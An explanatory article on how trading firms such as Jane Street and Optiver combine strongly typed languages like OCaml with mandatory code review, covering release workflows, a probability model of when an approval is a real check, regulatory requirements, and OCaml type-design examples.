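# Typed Languages and Mandatory Code Review in Trading Firms

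## How trading code is written, reviewed and released

Trading firms buy and sell securities such as shares, bonds and options. At many of them, software places the orders, and people write, read and supervise that software. Trading code is the software that decides on, creates or sends orders to a market, together with the limits and settings that control it. A fault in trading code can lose a great deal of money quickly, so firms put checks between the programmer and the market. These include strongly typed programming languages, which let a computer reject some faulty programs before they run, and mandatory code review, in which named people must read a change before the firm uses it.

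Jane Street is the best-known firm to rely on both typed languages and mandatory code review. A small group of traders and technologists founded it in New York in 2000. By mid-2026, according to Jane Street's *Who we are*, it had more than 3,000 employees and traded on over 200 venues in 45 countries. Much of its business is market making, which means keeping offers to buy and sell open on many exchanges at once and earning the gap between the two prices. It writes most of its software in OCaml, a language developed at the French research institute INRIA that few other companies use.

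### Why people approve the code and not the trade

Optiver, another market maker, started as a single trader on the floor of Amsterdam's options exchange (Built In, *Code Review Matters*, 2020). A floor trader can judge each trade before making it, but a program trades too fast for anyone to do that. *Caml trading* (Minsky and Weeks, 2008), an account of programming at Jane Street by two of its staff, reports that a trading system may receive tens of thousands of market updates a second, and that a few milliseconds of response time can make a substantial difference to profit. A person who took five seconds to approve each order would approve fewer than 5,000 in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, and most of the prices behind those orders would have moved before approval.

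People therefore have to judge the code, and the limits on how much it may trade, before it runs in the live market. A release approval is the decision by named people that a version of the code may run there. It covers every order that version will send, so one wrong approval can do far more damage than one bad trade. In *OCaml for the Masses* (2011), Minsky wrote that his firm most feared a program that makes the same bad decision again and again in a tight loop.

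After the release, people can watch the program and switch it off, but they can't take back the trades it has already made. Bacarella (2026), who worked on Jane Street's systems team, recalls in *How a false smoke alarm almost drowned Jane Street's only NYC datacenter* that the firm kept its machine room close to the trading floor for years, partly so that somebody could run across the hall and pull the power cables on a runaway system.

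### Source code, types and diffs

Programmers write source code, which is text in a programming language. A program called a compiler translates this text into machine instructions, or stops with an error message if the text breaks the language's rules. In some languages, these rules include static types. A static type is a label that limits what a value can be and what the program can do with it. The compiler checks these limits before the program runs. "Strongly typed" is a looser term for languages that give programmers few ways around such checks.

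Minsky and Weeks give a small example of an order with four parts: a stock symbol (text), a price (a decimal number), a quantity (a whole number) and a direction (Buy or Sell). If a programmer puts the price, 38.59, where the quantity belongs, the compiler reports an error and doesn't produce a program. It would not catch a programmer writing 12,000 shares instead of 1,200, because both are whole numbers.

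OCaml is also a functional language, meaning that programmers build programs mainly from functions that each compute a result from their inputs. A value in OCaml can't change unless the programmer has explicitly made it changeable, so someone reading the code has fewer places to search when working out how a number was produced.

A firm keeps its source code in a repository, a shared store that holds every file and its history. Each programmer works on a separate copy. Merging a change means combining it with the shared version, including anything colleagues have altered in the meantime. A diff is a list of the lines that differ between two versions of the code. In code review, someone other than the author reads a change before the firm releases it. Reviewers normally read the diff and look up the surrounding code when they need it.

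### One change, from edit to market

Suppose a programmer at Jane Street wants a trading program to withdraw its offers for a share whenever the latest price data for that share is more than one second old. The change would go through Iron, a review and release system that the firm built in-house. Jane Street still had Iron in 2025, according to AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk.

The programmer begins by opening a feature, which is Jane Street's name for one separately reviewed and released change. A feature has an owner, a description and a base revision, which is the version of the shared code that reviewers compare the change with. At least one person must read the whole feature. According to Jane Street's *Patch review vs diff review revisited*, there is usually one such reader besides the owner. The programmer then edits the code. A large language model may have drafted some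 of the lines, since most of the firm's engineers now use these models daily, according to Jane Street's *Our software engineering interviews are changing (a little)* (November 2026).

Next the programmer compiles the code and runs the tests. The compiler is the first thing that can stop the change, even if no one has noticed a problem. A test runs a piece of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For this change, a test might supply a price that is two seconds old and check that the offers disappear. A programmer will also test a price that is exactly one second old, or one with a timestamp slightly in the future, only if someone thinks of it.

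The author then reads the diff once more and passes it to the seconder, the reviewer who reads the whole feature first and must be ready to defend it to others. The seconder writes comments into the code itself, in a special format, and may fix small things directly. Once the seconder approves, the change goes to the file reviewers, who have a standing duty to read every change to a given file. The number of file reviewers depends on the risk. Jane Street's *Scrutinizing your code in style*, a post from about 2014, specifies three for every file in the critical path, the systems that help carry an order to the market. File reviewers were optional and rare for the rough tools that trading desks write to display information. The one-second rule is in the critical path, so each of its files would have three file reviewers.

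Each of these readers can stop the change by withholding approval. A programmer at Jane Street explained in a 2017 talk that Iron's central server blocks the release of a feature while anyone still has reading to do or a comment remains open. A developer who knows of an unfixed bug can also lock a feature, and colleagues then have to ask before releasing it.

Jane Street's *Ironing out your release process* describes how a program called Hydra releases a feature after review. Hydra merges the feature with the latest shared code, compiles the result, runs all the tests, and then calls Iron's release command, which checks again that the review is complete. If anything fails, the person who submitted the feature gets an email. Hydra repeats the tests because two changes that each work alone can fail together. For example, while our programmer was waiting for reviewers, a colleague may have switched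 the program's clock from seconds to milliseconds, so an age limit of "1" now means one millisecond instead of one second.

Testing before the merge takes time. Jane Street's *Making never break the build scale* describes full builds of two hours and more, and changes that sometimes took 24 hours to get through, until the firm made its builds faster and sent fewer, larger requests. The alternative is to merge first and test afterwards, which the same post describes as a common mistake. Colleagues then work on top of broken code until somebody finds out whose change broke it.

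Jane Street calls this merge a "release". Starting the new code in the live market is a separate, later step, which the firm calls rolling into production, and it gives people another chance to hold the change back. The owners of a project can keep its releases apart from the main line, for example while users try out a version, and decide which changes go in. Even so, the release approval depends heavily on the reading before the merge, because the firm wants its shared code to be ready to roll, or close to it, at any time. Jane Street rejects some companies' practice of merging unfinished code and disabling it with a setting, since that would put untrusted code into a live system in the hope that nothing ever activates it.

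The firm also keeps its configuration files and trading limits in Iron, where they go through review. The people with authority over limits must approve a new limit before anyone can release it, because correct code with a limit ten times too high can do as much harm as faulty code. After release, the program sends its orders by itself, and a person who sees something wrong can only halt it.

### Jane Street's move to OCaml

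Jane Street reviewed code before it began using OCaml. Its first core trading systems were Excel spreadsheets with a large amount of code in VBA, Excel's built-in programming language, and senior traders read that code before it went live. In Jane Street's *Jane and the Compiler*, a talk from about 2018, Minsky recalled that the VBA was good, plain and easy to follow. But programmers had to copy code between systems and repeat every correction by hand, the spreadsheets were slow, and nobody could change them with much confidence.

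OCaml was first brought in for research. Minsky joined part-time in 2002, while he was a postdoctoral researcher, to do statistical work on trading strategies. He used OCaml because he knew it from graduate school, and he expected to throw the code away. Six months and 80,000 lines of code later, he took a full-time job and began to hire a research group.

The firm first tried mainstream languages for its trading systems. Minsky and Weeks mention experiments with C#. Minsky's 2011 article also lists C# among the early languages, but says the failed rewrite, which began in 2003, was in Java. Both accounts describe the same problem with inheritance, which C# and Java encourage. Inheritance lets programmers define one piece of code as a variation on another, and people reading the code could not work out which variation would run at a given point. The Java version was harder to read than the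 VBA it was meant to replace. Because the firm relied mainly on reading code to protect itself, this was a good reason to drop the Java version.

In 2005 Jane Street made OCaml its main development language and started the rewrite again. A prototype took three months, and the system was trading three months later. Minsky and Weeks credit OCaml with higher standards of safety and a rate of change in the core systems ten times what they could have imagined before. They were describing their own decision and give no error counts from before and after, so their paper is good evidence of why the firm chose OCaml but much weaker evidence of its effects.

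The growth since then is easier to document. An early profile from Jane Street, then called Jane Street Capital, gives about 275,000 lines of OCaml. In 2008 the firm had over 130 employees, including more than twenty OCaml programmers, and "hundreds of thousands" of lines. By 2011 it had nearly two million lines and 65 people who used the language every day; traders had started to learn it in 2010. Jane Street's *How we accidentally built a better build system for OCaml* gives 4 million lines for 2016 and 65 million for January 2025. OCaml's *Large Scale Trading System* gives the latest count of OCaml programmers, over five hundred. The page is undated but lists 30 million lines of code, so it was probably written between 2016 and 2025.

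Jane Street now also uses Python, a language without compulsory static types, and the 2025 count includes another 5 million lines of it. McMurray (2026), in *Jane Street CTO*, links Python's arrival to machine learning, and in June 2026 Jane Street described it as the firm's second major language. Jane Street's *The Saga of Multicore OCaml* confirms that the fast trading systems were still in OCaml around 2025.

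Someone who read 1,000 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to read 65 million lines, and the code would change in the meantime. Reviewers of a codebase that size can only read changes, and the firm has to choose which code to assign to its most careful reviewers. Jane Street describes the critical path as a small subset of its systems.

### How common the two practices are

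Few firms followed Jane Street in its choice of language. In 2008 Minsky and Weeks saw little functional programming on Wall Street. Programmers there used Perl and VBA for quick jobs, C and C++ where speed mattered, and Java and C# for nearly everything else. Minsky and Weeks name two exceptions, the financial software company LexiFi and the bank Credit Suisse First Boston. Both were in derivatives modeling, which involves working out what a contract is worth, a different task from sending orders to an exchange. Ten years later Minsky still called OCaml "almost comically obscure".

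Optiver requires code review without using any such language. Parker Brown, a software engineer there, told Built In that nobody can merge a change until someone on a list of approved reviewers, usually an expert in that part of the system, has agreed to it. At least two people therefore know about every change. Brown also said that a review with no comments was far more frightening than one with a hundred. This is one engineer's account on a promotional page, so it establishes that the rule existed in 2020 but is little evidence of how strictly reviewers read the code.

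Nobody seems to have counted how many trading firms follow either practice, so the claim that review is more common rests on these few cases and on the work each practice takes to adopt. A firm can introduce Optiver's rule by changing a setting in the software that holds its code, whatever language the code is in. Jane Street had to rewrite its core trading systems in its typed language and teach its traders to program in it.

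## When an approval is a real check

Optiver and Jane Street both block a change until someone other than its author has approved it. This rule protects the firm only if the approver would reject a faulty change. If the approver would agree to anything, the review takes time without reducing the firm's risk.

An approval is a real check when the approver would probably have refused it if the code had been wrong. Wrong code here means code that would do something in the market that the firm doesn't want, even if it made money.

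### What approval does to the risk

In an invented example, programmers submit 1,000 changes, and 100 of them (10%) are bad. The approver approves 855 of the 900 good changes (95%). The chance that an approved change is bad then depends on how many of the 100 bad changes the approver also approves.

| Share of bad changes approved | Bad changes approved | All changes approved | Chance that an approved change is bad |
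|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 950 | 10% |
| 60% | 60 | 915 | 6.6% |
| 20% | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |

In general, let *p* be the share of submitted changes that are bad, *b* the share of bad changes that the approver lets through, and *g* the share of good ones. Then

chance that an approved change is bad = *pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

With *b* at 20%, this is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3%. If *b* equals *g*, they cancel out and the result is *p*, so the approval doesn't change the probability.

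An approver who lets through 95% of good and bad changes alike does no better than someone who refuses one change in twenty at random. This approver would still turn down 50 changes out of 1,000 and might look conscientious. An approver who lets through 60% of the bad changes does some good, but this isn't a real check, because a bad change is still more likely than not to be approved. If the approver lets through only 20% of the bad changes, the approval is a real check, although one in five still gets through.

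Strictness alone doesn't make an approval a real check. If 10% of submitted changes are bad, someone who refused 80% of all changes at random would stop most of the bad ones, but about 10% of the approved changes would still be bad. The approver has to refuse bad changes much more often than good ones.

It is hard to tell from outside which kind of approver a firm has. The die-roller approves 95% of all changes and the careful reader 87.5%, so their approval rates look similar even though the risk differs more than fourfold. A low rate of failures after release is weak evidence of careful review, because the programmers may have made few mistakes. To measure *b*, a firm would have to know about all its bad changes, including those that have not yet caused trouble.

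The percentages also weight all bad changes equally. An approver who catches 80 misspelled warnings and misses 20 faults in the order size gets the same 2.3% as one who catches 80 order-size faults and misses 20 misspelled warnings.

### What an approver needs

An approver must understand the code to tell whether it is good or bad. One who can't follow it has to go by signs such as the author's reputation or the length of the change. These may carry some information, but they don't help catch a good programmer's rare mistake in a short change.

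The approver must also be independent of the author, and being a different person is not enough. Suppose both believe that an exchange quotes a share in pounds when it actually uses pence. The approver may then read every line carefully and still miss the error. If half of the bad changes in the example came from such shared mistakes, and the approver let through 95% of those and 20% of the rest, then 57.5% of all bad changes would pass. The risk after approval would be 6.3%, nearly as high as with the approver who lets through 60%.

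Approvers must be able to refuse a change without suffering too much for it. An approver who recognizes 80 of the 100 bad changes, but objects to only half of them because a trading desk is waiting for the release, lets through 60. That brings the risk back to 6.6%, even though the approver understands the changes as well as before. Some pressure is unavoidable in trading, since each day without a new feature may be a day of missed profit, but a firm can influence how much of the blame for the delay falls on the person who refused.

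Finally, the version that runs must be the version that was approved. Suppose a change has a 2.3% chance of being bad after the careful reader passes it, and a programmer then makes one more edit that nobody reads. If that edit has the usual 10% chance of being bad, the chance that at least one of the two is bad is about 12%, higher than the 10% for a single unreviewed change. Late changes to settings can have the same effect. According to the FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015), a set of recommendations from the futures industry's trade association, settings such as risk limits are often separate from the software and can be changed on demand. The FIA also advises firms to have a clear procedure for skipping the normal steps in an emergency, so a hurried repair may run without the approval that a routine change would need.

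### Tests, order limits and signatures

Firms have other safeguards around a release that are easy to confuse with approval, such as testing. Tests take little effort to repeat and can block a change automatically. Their results are useful evidence for an approver, but an approver who only checks whether the tests passed adds nothing, since a computer could have rejected the same changes.

After a release, automatic order limits apply to each order, whether or not anyone has understood the code behind it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), which regulators call RTS 6, makes these limits compulsory in the European Union. Firms must block orders that are unusually large or fall outside a set price range, and must cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. They must also count how often a strategy has repeated itself. After a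 set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

These limits reduce the damage from bad code but can't detect it. A program that confused buying with selling could send thousands of orders of normal size at normal prices. A limit on the firm's total holding would stop it only after it had built up the largest permitted holding in the wrong direction. When some limits halt a system, a person has to decide whether to turn it back on. Whoever does so is approving code to run, probably under time pressure, and needs the same understanding and freedom to refuse as the person who approved the release.

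The European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to record what each material change to their trading software was, when it happened, who made it and who approved it. This record helps investigators after a loss, and reviewers may read more carefully when their name is on it. But it doesn't show whether they read the change, because someone who approved changes at random could complete the same record.

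### The argument that typed code can be approved with understanding

Minsky and Weeks gave a reason in 2008 to expect more from Jane Street's approvals. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. A reviewer's main task is to put together an informal proof that the code does the right thing.
2. Types can carry part of that proof, and the compiler checks that part.
3. Therefore people can approve well-typed code because they understand it, and don't have to take it on trust.

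An informal proof is a chain of reasons in the reader's head. Under the rule from the previous section, for example, a program must withdraw its offers for a share when the latest price is more than one second old. To prove informally that the code follows this rule, a reader would have to establish that the program records the time of every price, measures the age of a price in the same unit as the limit, and checks the age often enough even when no new prices arrive, and that no other part of the program puts the offers back.

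Reviewers may not do this. The FIA lists three possible goals of a code review: confirming that the code will work as intended, mentoring a programmer, and telling colleagues about new code. A reviewer can achieve the last two without proving anything. Minsky and Weeks themselves call the proof difficult, and a reviewer may overlook a gap in it because no machine checks the reasoning. Minsky wrote in June 2026 that he had been telling people for 25 years that Jane Street was not interested in formal methods, the mathematical techniques that would let a machine check it. A proof also needs a statement of what "the right thing" is, and reviewers who infer the purpose of a change from the code alone may mistake what the code does for what it should do.

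The claim about types is easier to defend, because the compiler checks them every time. In the one-second rule, suitable types could keep a programmer from comparing seconds with milliseconds, but they could not establish that one second is the right limit, or that nobody has forgotten another part of the program that sends offers. The objection is therefore that the compiler may take over the easier part of the proof and leave the reader to find the mistakes that cost the most. Minsky and Weeks tried to write types that rule out erroneous combinations of values, and they concede that this is not always possible.

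They also report that programmers who needed speed sometimes wrote less readable or less clearly correct code to suit the OCaml compiler, which in 2008 did little to make programs faster. Sometimes these programmers duplicated code, although Minsky and Weeks warn that people read repetitive code less carefully and miss bugs in it. The pressure to write this way was probably strongest in the trading systems, where speed affects profits and the firm most needed readable code.

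Even so, a partial proof is useful if it lets reviewers spend their time on the questions it leaves open, though how much it helps them has to be measured.

### The partners as readers

Jane Street's main evidence that people can understand such code when they approve it was its own practice. Minsky and Weeks report that several partners reviewed almost every line of code that went into the firm's core trading systems. Some of these partners had little training in programming or computer science, and one had seriously used only Visual Basic before OCaml.

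The FIA's guide advises that reviewers should have the knowledge of context, business and programming needed for an accurate review. Jane Street's partners presumably knew the business better than most of its programmers did, but some of them did not know enough about programming to meet this standard. Such a reader can follow each line and still miss how two parts of a program affect each other. Code that is pleasant to read may even make this worse by making the reader overconfident.

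There is some evidence that the partners really read the code. They complained about inheritance when the firm tried C#, which people who sign without reading don't usually do. They were also in a good position to refuse a release, because they were senior to the programmers and the firm traded with its own capital, so a bad release would lose the firm's money rather than a client's. Their independence is less certain, because a partner and a programmer might share a mistaken idea about a market and both miss the resulting fault in the code.

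All this makes it plausible that the partners' approval was a real check, but Minsky and Weeks don't report how many bad changes the partners stopped or let through, so we can't calculate the figure corresponding to *b*. Jane Street was also much smaller then, and it is probably too large now for a few partners to read almost every new line. The firm still relies on human reviewers, however, and Minsky (2026) argued in *Now more than ever* that code review remains crucial for code quality and for people's understanding of the code.

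### What regulators ask for

Regulators also want named people to approve trading code, but none of the documents compared here requires a firm to have anyone read it. Only RTS 6 is itself law. Britain kept the regulation when it left the EU, and the British version, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), has the same articles on testing and authorization. In the United States, FINRA, which supervises securities brokers, collected suggested practices in its 2015 Notice 15-09, *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices*.

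Two documents from the past eighteen months show how supervisors now apply the European rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and published its findings in the *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025). The EU's markets authority, ESMA, advised national supervisors in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026).

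Britain's FCA came closer to asking for code review in an older report, *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), which described good and poor practices that the regulator had seen at firms. The PRA (2018), which supervises British banks and the largest investment firms, set out its own expectations.

| Document | Force | Before release | Reading source code |
|---|---|---|---|
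| RTS 6, European Commission | Law | Tests by a set method; authorization by a person whom senior management designates | No mention |
| Notice 15-09, FINRA | Suggestions | Review of test results; approval steps that suit the scope of the change | One mention, as something supervisors should not need at first |
| 2025 review, FCA | Findings under existing rules | Clear, documented procedures for testing and deployment | No mention |
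| 2026 briefing, ESMA | Non-binding guidance | Documented tests and authorizations; a time, an approval and a record for each material change | No mention |
| 2018 report, FCA | Good and poor practice | Independent challenge and sign-off | Good practice includes a separate team that checks the quality of code |
| 2018 statement, PRA | Expectations | Successful tests; sign-off by each relevant department | No mention |
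| 2015 guide, FIA | Industry advice | Review and approval by a responsible party | Optional |

FINRA's one mention is part of its advice to keep a short description of each algorithm, so that supervisors and compliance staff could learn what the algorithm is for without starting from the code. This is sensible, but it provides only half of what an informal proof needs, because approvers who know what the program should do still have to find out whether it does it. FINRA also advises firms to pay more attention to the material portions of the code, but it doesn't suggest that anyone read them.

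The European Commission's RTS 6 requires a designated person to review every material change to the live trading environment, in proportion to the size of the change. That person could read the diff, or could read a summary and a list of passed tests, so "review" does not necessarily mean reading code. The FCA's 2018 phrase about the quality of code is more specific, but it does not clearly call for people to read the code either, because a team could check quality with tests and automatic tools.

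The PRA expects firms to have code tested by a competent team that took no part in developing it, and FINRA suggests keeping testing independent of development. In 2018 the FCA called for challenge by "objective, competent and informed parties", and described a simple final sign-off by a few people with no independent representative as poor practice. It also criticized compliance departments that joined the process only at that last stage. By then the work is finished and the trading desk is waiting, so refusing approval is most disruptive.

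ESMA has strict guidance on the independence of staff who monitor live trading, but not of those who approve code. It does not regard the head of a trading desk as independent of the desk's traders, and it does not think an IT department has the powers needed to challenge a trader. If the same is true of code releases, the programmers who can best understand a change may lack the authority to refuse it, and the risk and compliance staff who have that authority may not understand the code.

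In 2025, the FCA found that compliance staff at some of the ten firms had very strong technical knowledge and often questioned developers about how an algorithm would behave. At others, compliance staff knew less and were less able to challenge trading behaviour. Most of the ten had documented deployment procedures with clear accountability, and many required several departments to approve an algorithm. Involving several departments may still add little to the check if none of their representatives can judge the code.

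Another weak point is that someone must decide which changes are substantial or material. RTS 6 requires authorization for new algorithms and substantial updates, and a review for material changes. If a firm wrongly classes a dangerous change as minor, the designated person may never see it. A one-line edit to a limit can be such a change, and ESMA advises firms to consider new tests after any change to a risk threshold. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Similarly, the PRA would not expect a firm to split a significant change into smaller ones so that each gets a less rigorous test. Some firms in the FCA's 2025 review avoided this decision by sending every change to a senior manager for approval, and some searched for material changes they had missed.

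Regulators may have practical reasons for not requiring anyone to read the code. Firms differ in size, languages and methods, and the industry resists uniform rules. The FIA argued against prescribing any programming language, because engineers forced to use an unfamiliar one might add risk. Documents are also easier to inspect than judgment. For its 2025 review, the FCA studied the firms' self-assessments, validation reports and supporting papers, requested data and held meetings. An inspector can learn from these whether a firm has an approval procedure and follows it, but not how many bad changes the approvers would let through. A firm whose designated manager signs after glancing at the test results and a firm whose partners read almost every line could both comply with the authorization article of RTS 6.

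## How static types help a reader check code

Someone who reads a change closely, as Jane Street's partners did, needs to know things that the changed lines don't show. For example, if a line uses an order's fill price (the price at which the order traded), the reader needs to know whether an order can reach that line without one. In many languages the reader has to search the rest of the program to find out, but in OCaml the reader can often tell from the type, because the compiler has already checked every use of that type.

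Minsky and Weeks sum up their effort to rule out erroneous combinations of values in a maxim, "make illegal states unrepresentable".

### An order with four statuses

Suppose a program stores each order as a record, which is a bundle of named fields:

```ocaml
type status = Pending | Open | Filled | Cancelled

type order =
  { symbol          : string
  ; quantity        : int
  ; status          : status
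  ; exchange_number : int option
  ; fill_price      : float option
  ; cancel_reason   : string option
  }
```

The word `option` marks a field that may be empty. Three such fields give eight patterns of full and empty, and each pattern can occur with any of the four statuses, so the type allows 32 combinations. Only four of them make sense:

| Status | Exchange number | Fill price | Cancel reason |
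|---|---|---|---|
| Pending (the exchange has not replied yet) | empty | empty | empty |
| Open | present | empty | empty |
| Filled | present | present | empty |
| Cancelled | present | empty | present |

The other 28 include a filled order with no price and a pending order with a reason for its cancellation. Anyone reviewing a function that handles orders has to consider whether one of these could turn up there. A variant type, whose values take one of a fixed list of forms, each with its own data, makes this unnecessary:

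```ocaml
type status =
  | Pending
  | Open      of { exchange_number : int }
  | Filled    of { exchange_number : int; fill_price : float }
  | Cancelled of { exchange_number : int; cancel_reason : string }

type order = { symbol : string; quantity : int; status : status }
```

A programmer who tries to create a filled order without a price now gets a compiler error. Minsky made the same kind of change in 2011 to a record that described a network connection. The record's three states and five optional fields allowed 96 combinations, but his rules permitted only four. With the original record, he wrote, programmers would have to document the rules, test them and take care not to break them in later edits. Putting the rules in the type makes them harder to break by accident.

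To use such an order, a function goes through the possible forms with `match`:

```ocaml
let can_still_trade order =
  match order.status with
  | Pending  | Open _      -> true
  | Filled _ | Cancelled _ -> false
```

The underscore means the function ignores the data attached to that form. A firm might use this function to add up the shares it could still buy.

Exchanges often fill an order in parts, so a programmer might add a fifth form, `Partly_filled`. The compiler would then report that the match in `can_still_trade` is not exhaustive, with the file and line and `Partly_filled` as an example of a missing case. It would do the same for every other function that lists the forms one by one. The reviewer could then concentrate on how each function handles the new form instead of searching for forgotten functions. The reviewer still needs to check this because the compiler would accept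 `Partly_filled _ -> false`, which is wrong because the rest of the order can still trade.

The compiler's list is complete only if programmers avoid catch-all cases, which match anything not yet mentioned. Real World OCaml's *Variants* (2022), a textbook chapter, advises against them. If the last line of `can_still_trade` had been `| _ -> false`, the compiler would have reported nothing, and the program would have treated a partly filled order as finished. For an order of 10,000 shares with 1,000 filled, the firm would overlook 9,000 shares that it might still have to buy. According to the chapter, the compiler's message about a missing case is only a warning by default, so the firm has to configure its compiler to treat it as an error.

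Catch-alls are easy to write, though Jane Street's coding practices avoided them as early as 2008. A snippet in Jane Street's *Effective ML Revisited*, from a guest lecture at Harvard, computes how a message from the market changes the firm's position. It handles executed trades and returns zero for everything else. That is correct for the three kinds of message in the snippet, but if somebody added a fourth kind that corrected an earlier trade, the result would be wrong without any warning. *Tsonnet #44*, a programmer's account of writing an interpreter in OCaml, reports a real case of this failure, in which catch-alls in three files hid each new form the programmer added. OCaml has an optional warning against catch-alls, though users in *Fragile pattern-matching not detected* found that it skips some built-in types. The compiler also can't help with a plain test such as `if order.status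 = Pending`, which has no list of cases to check.

### Has anything changed, and can this fail?

Suppose one line checks an order against the size limit and a much later line sends it. If the code in between can change the quantity, the order sent may exceed the limit. OCaml values are fixed by default, so a reader who finds no `mutable` mark in the record's definition doesn't need to check the code in between for such a change. Some data in a trading program, such as its current position, must change. Minsky wrote that even a well-written OCaml system almost always has mutable data, and that its programmers carefully limit it.

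Labelled arguments let a reader check a call without looking up the function. A function that subtracts a bid from an offer takes two decimal numbers, so the code compiles even if a caller swaps them. With labels, the call is written `spread ~bid:10.00 ~offer:10.02`, and the order no longer matters. A programmer can still put the wrong number after a label, but a reader can see the mistake in the call.

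A reader also needs to know whether a call can fail, for example when a program looks up the trading limit for a share that has none. In many languages the function would raise an exception, which abandons the current work and jumps to the code that handles such failures, possibly in a distant file. OCaml has exceptions too, and its types don't record them, so Minsky and Weeks avoided them as much as possible and wrote functions that return failures as ordinary values. In the *Effective ML* snippets, a search function called `find` returns an `option`, and the version that raises an exception is named `find_exn` as a warning. A caller of `find` must include code for the case where there is no result. The compiler would accept a line that replaces a missing limit with the largest possible number, but a reviewer would see that line in the diff.

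### Which values can exist here?

An `int` field for the quantity can hold −500 or 50 million. To restrict the range, a programmer can define the quantity in a module, a named unit of code that controls what the rest of the program may use. The module can make the type abstract, which hides how the value is stored, or private, which lets other code read the value but create one only through the module's functions. If `Quantity.create` rejects anything below 1 or above 10,000, a reader who sees a `Quantity.t` elsewhere can learn its range by reading only that module.

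This guarantee is weaker than the one from the order's variant type. *Names are not type safety* (King, 2020) makes the same point about Haskell, a language related to OCaml. The type itself does not exclude 50 million, so the limit holds only if the module offers no way around its check. King shows that one innocuous line, which asks the Haskell compiler to generate standard conversion functions, can create a way around it. Jane Street's tools carry a similar risk because they generate functions that turn text into OCaml values. If the `Quantity` module made the generated function available to other code, a program could read 50,000,000 from a file without calling `create`. King advises programmers to audit every change to such a module, so a firm's most careful reviewers would be most useful there.

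Phantom types go a step further and attach a label that exists only for the compiler. *Phantom type examples in Ocaml* (2012) uses feet and metres: the program stores both as plain numbers, but the compiler refuses to add one to the other. Minsky and Weeks also used phantom types to keep track of which checks a piece of data had passed. For orders, this might look as follows:

```ocaml
type unchecked
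type checked

module Request : sig
  type 'label t
  val create : order -> unchecked t
  val check  : unchecked t -> (checked t, string) result
  val send   : checked t -> unit
end
```

Here `check` returns either a checked request or a message explaining the refusal, and `send` accepts only checked requests. If every order must go through `send`, a trading strategy that skips the limit check doesn't compile, so its reviewer needn't look for the check. Somebody still has to read `check` itself. *Lightweight static capabilities* applies the same idea to other conditions, such as using a file only while it is open.

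### Which code will this line run?

The partners who read Jane Street's early C# could not easily tell which code a method call would run, because of inheritance. For example, a C# program might have a class (a template for objects) called `Strategy`, with a method called `Price`. Two other classes inherit from `Strategy`, and each replaces `Price` with its own version. When a line elsewhere calls `s.Price()`, any of the three versions might run, depending on what kind of object `s` is at that point, so the reader has to trace where `s` came from. A new class can also change what this line does without appearing near it in the diff.

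Minsky and Weeks report that their reviewers found OCaml code easier to follow because they could reason from fixed features of the text, such as the boundaries between modules. A `match` on a variant also puts all the cases in one place. OCaml code can still be hard to follow because programs often pass one function to another, and the reader has to find out which function was passed. Minsky and Weeks labelled such arguments to give the reader a hint about which function to expect. OCaml also has inheritance, but Jane Street never used it.

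### Percentages and decimal fractions

Two per cent is 2 as a percentage and 0.02 as a decimal fraction. If both are plain numbers, the compiler can't tell them apart, and a mistake of this kind lay behind heavy losses for clients of the investment manager AXA Rosenberg. The remedy is to give each its own type:

```ocaml
module Fraction : sig
  type t = private float
  val of_float : float -> t
end = struct
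  type t = float
  let of_float x = x
end

module Percentage : sig
  type t = private float
  val of_float : float -> t
  val to_fraction : t -> Fraction.t
end = struct
  type t = float
  let of_float x = x
  let to_fraction x = Fraction.of_float (x /. 100.)
end

let raise_price price (by : Fraction.t) =
  price *. (1. +. (by :> float))
```

The `:>` in the last line converts the fraction back into a plain number for the multiplication. If the code used plain numbers throughout, a programmer who wanted to raise a $50 price by 2% could write `raise_price 50. 2.` and get $150. With these types, `raise_price 50. (Percentage.of_float 2.)` fails to compile because the function takes a `Fraction.t`. Converting the percentage with `to_fraction` first gives the correct result, $51.

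A test catches a faulty call only if it runs that call, whereas the compiler checks every call. In *Formal methods and the future of programming*, a post on Jane Street's blog, Minsky (2026) calls type systems "a kind of lightweight formal method" that has brought his firm enormous benefit. He gives the example of cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run hostile code. Well-chosen types can eliminate that weakness entirely, which is hard to do with tests.

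Jane Street's open-source OCaml library uses a single type for multiples, percentages and basis points (hundredths of a per cent). In *Module Core.Percent*, a programmer creates a value with `of_mult`, `of_percentage` or `of_bp`, which turn the number 5 into 500%, 5% or 0.05% respectively. Choosing the wrong function can therefore make a value wrong by a factor of up to 10,000. The compiler can't detect this mistake, because all three functions accept any decimal number. Reviewers still have to check the unit wherever a number enters the program, but not each time the program uses it afterwards.

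### A wrong direction, a low price and an excessive total

Minsky wrote that OCaml's type system is "helpless against many bugs". For example, if a programmer writes `Sell` where they meant `Buy`, the code still compiles because both are valid values of the same type.

Types can, however, make the direction of one trade depend on the direction of another. Suppose a firm offsets the risk of buying a fund by selling the shares that the fund holds. Phantom labels for the direction could require a function called `hedge` to return a sale when it takes a purchase. But the program could then no longer keep purchases and sales in one list without wrapping them in a further type, and functions that treat both alike would need more complicated types. The types also can't show whether buying the fund was a good idea, and the rule itself may be too simple. To offset the purchase of an inverse fund,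 which gains when the shares fall, the firm has to buy the shares.

A quote that is too low is harder still to rule out, because "too low" depends on the market at that moment. A type can keep pounds apart from pence, or bids from offers. It could also reject negative prices, a rule that would have seemed safe for oil until April 20, 2020, when an expiring US crude oil contract settled at −$37.63 a barrel. To compare a quote with the latest market price, the program must run a check while it is trading. The type can then force every quote through that check, as with `Request`. But someone has to choose how far from the market a quote may be, and the market can move after the check and before the program sends the quote.

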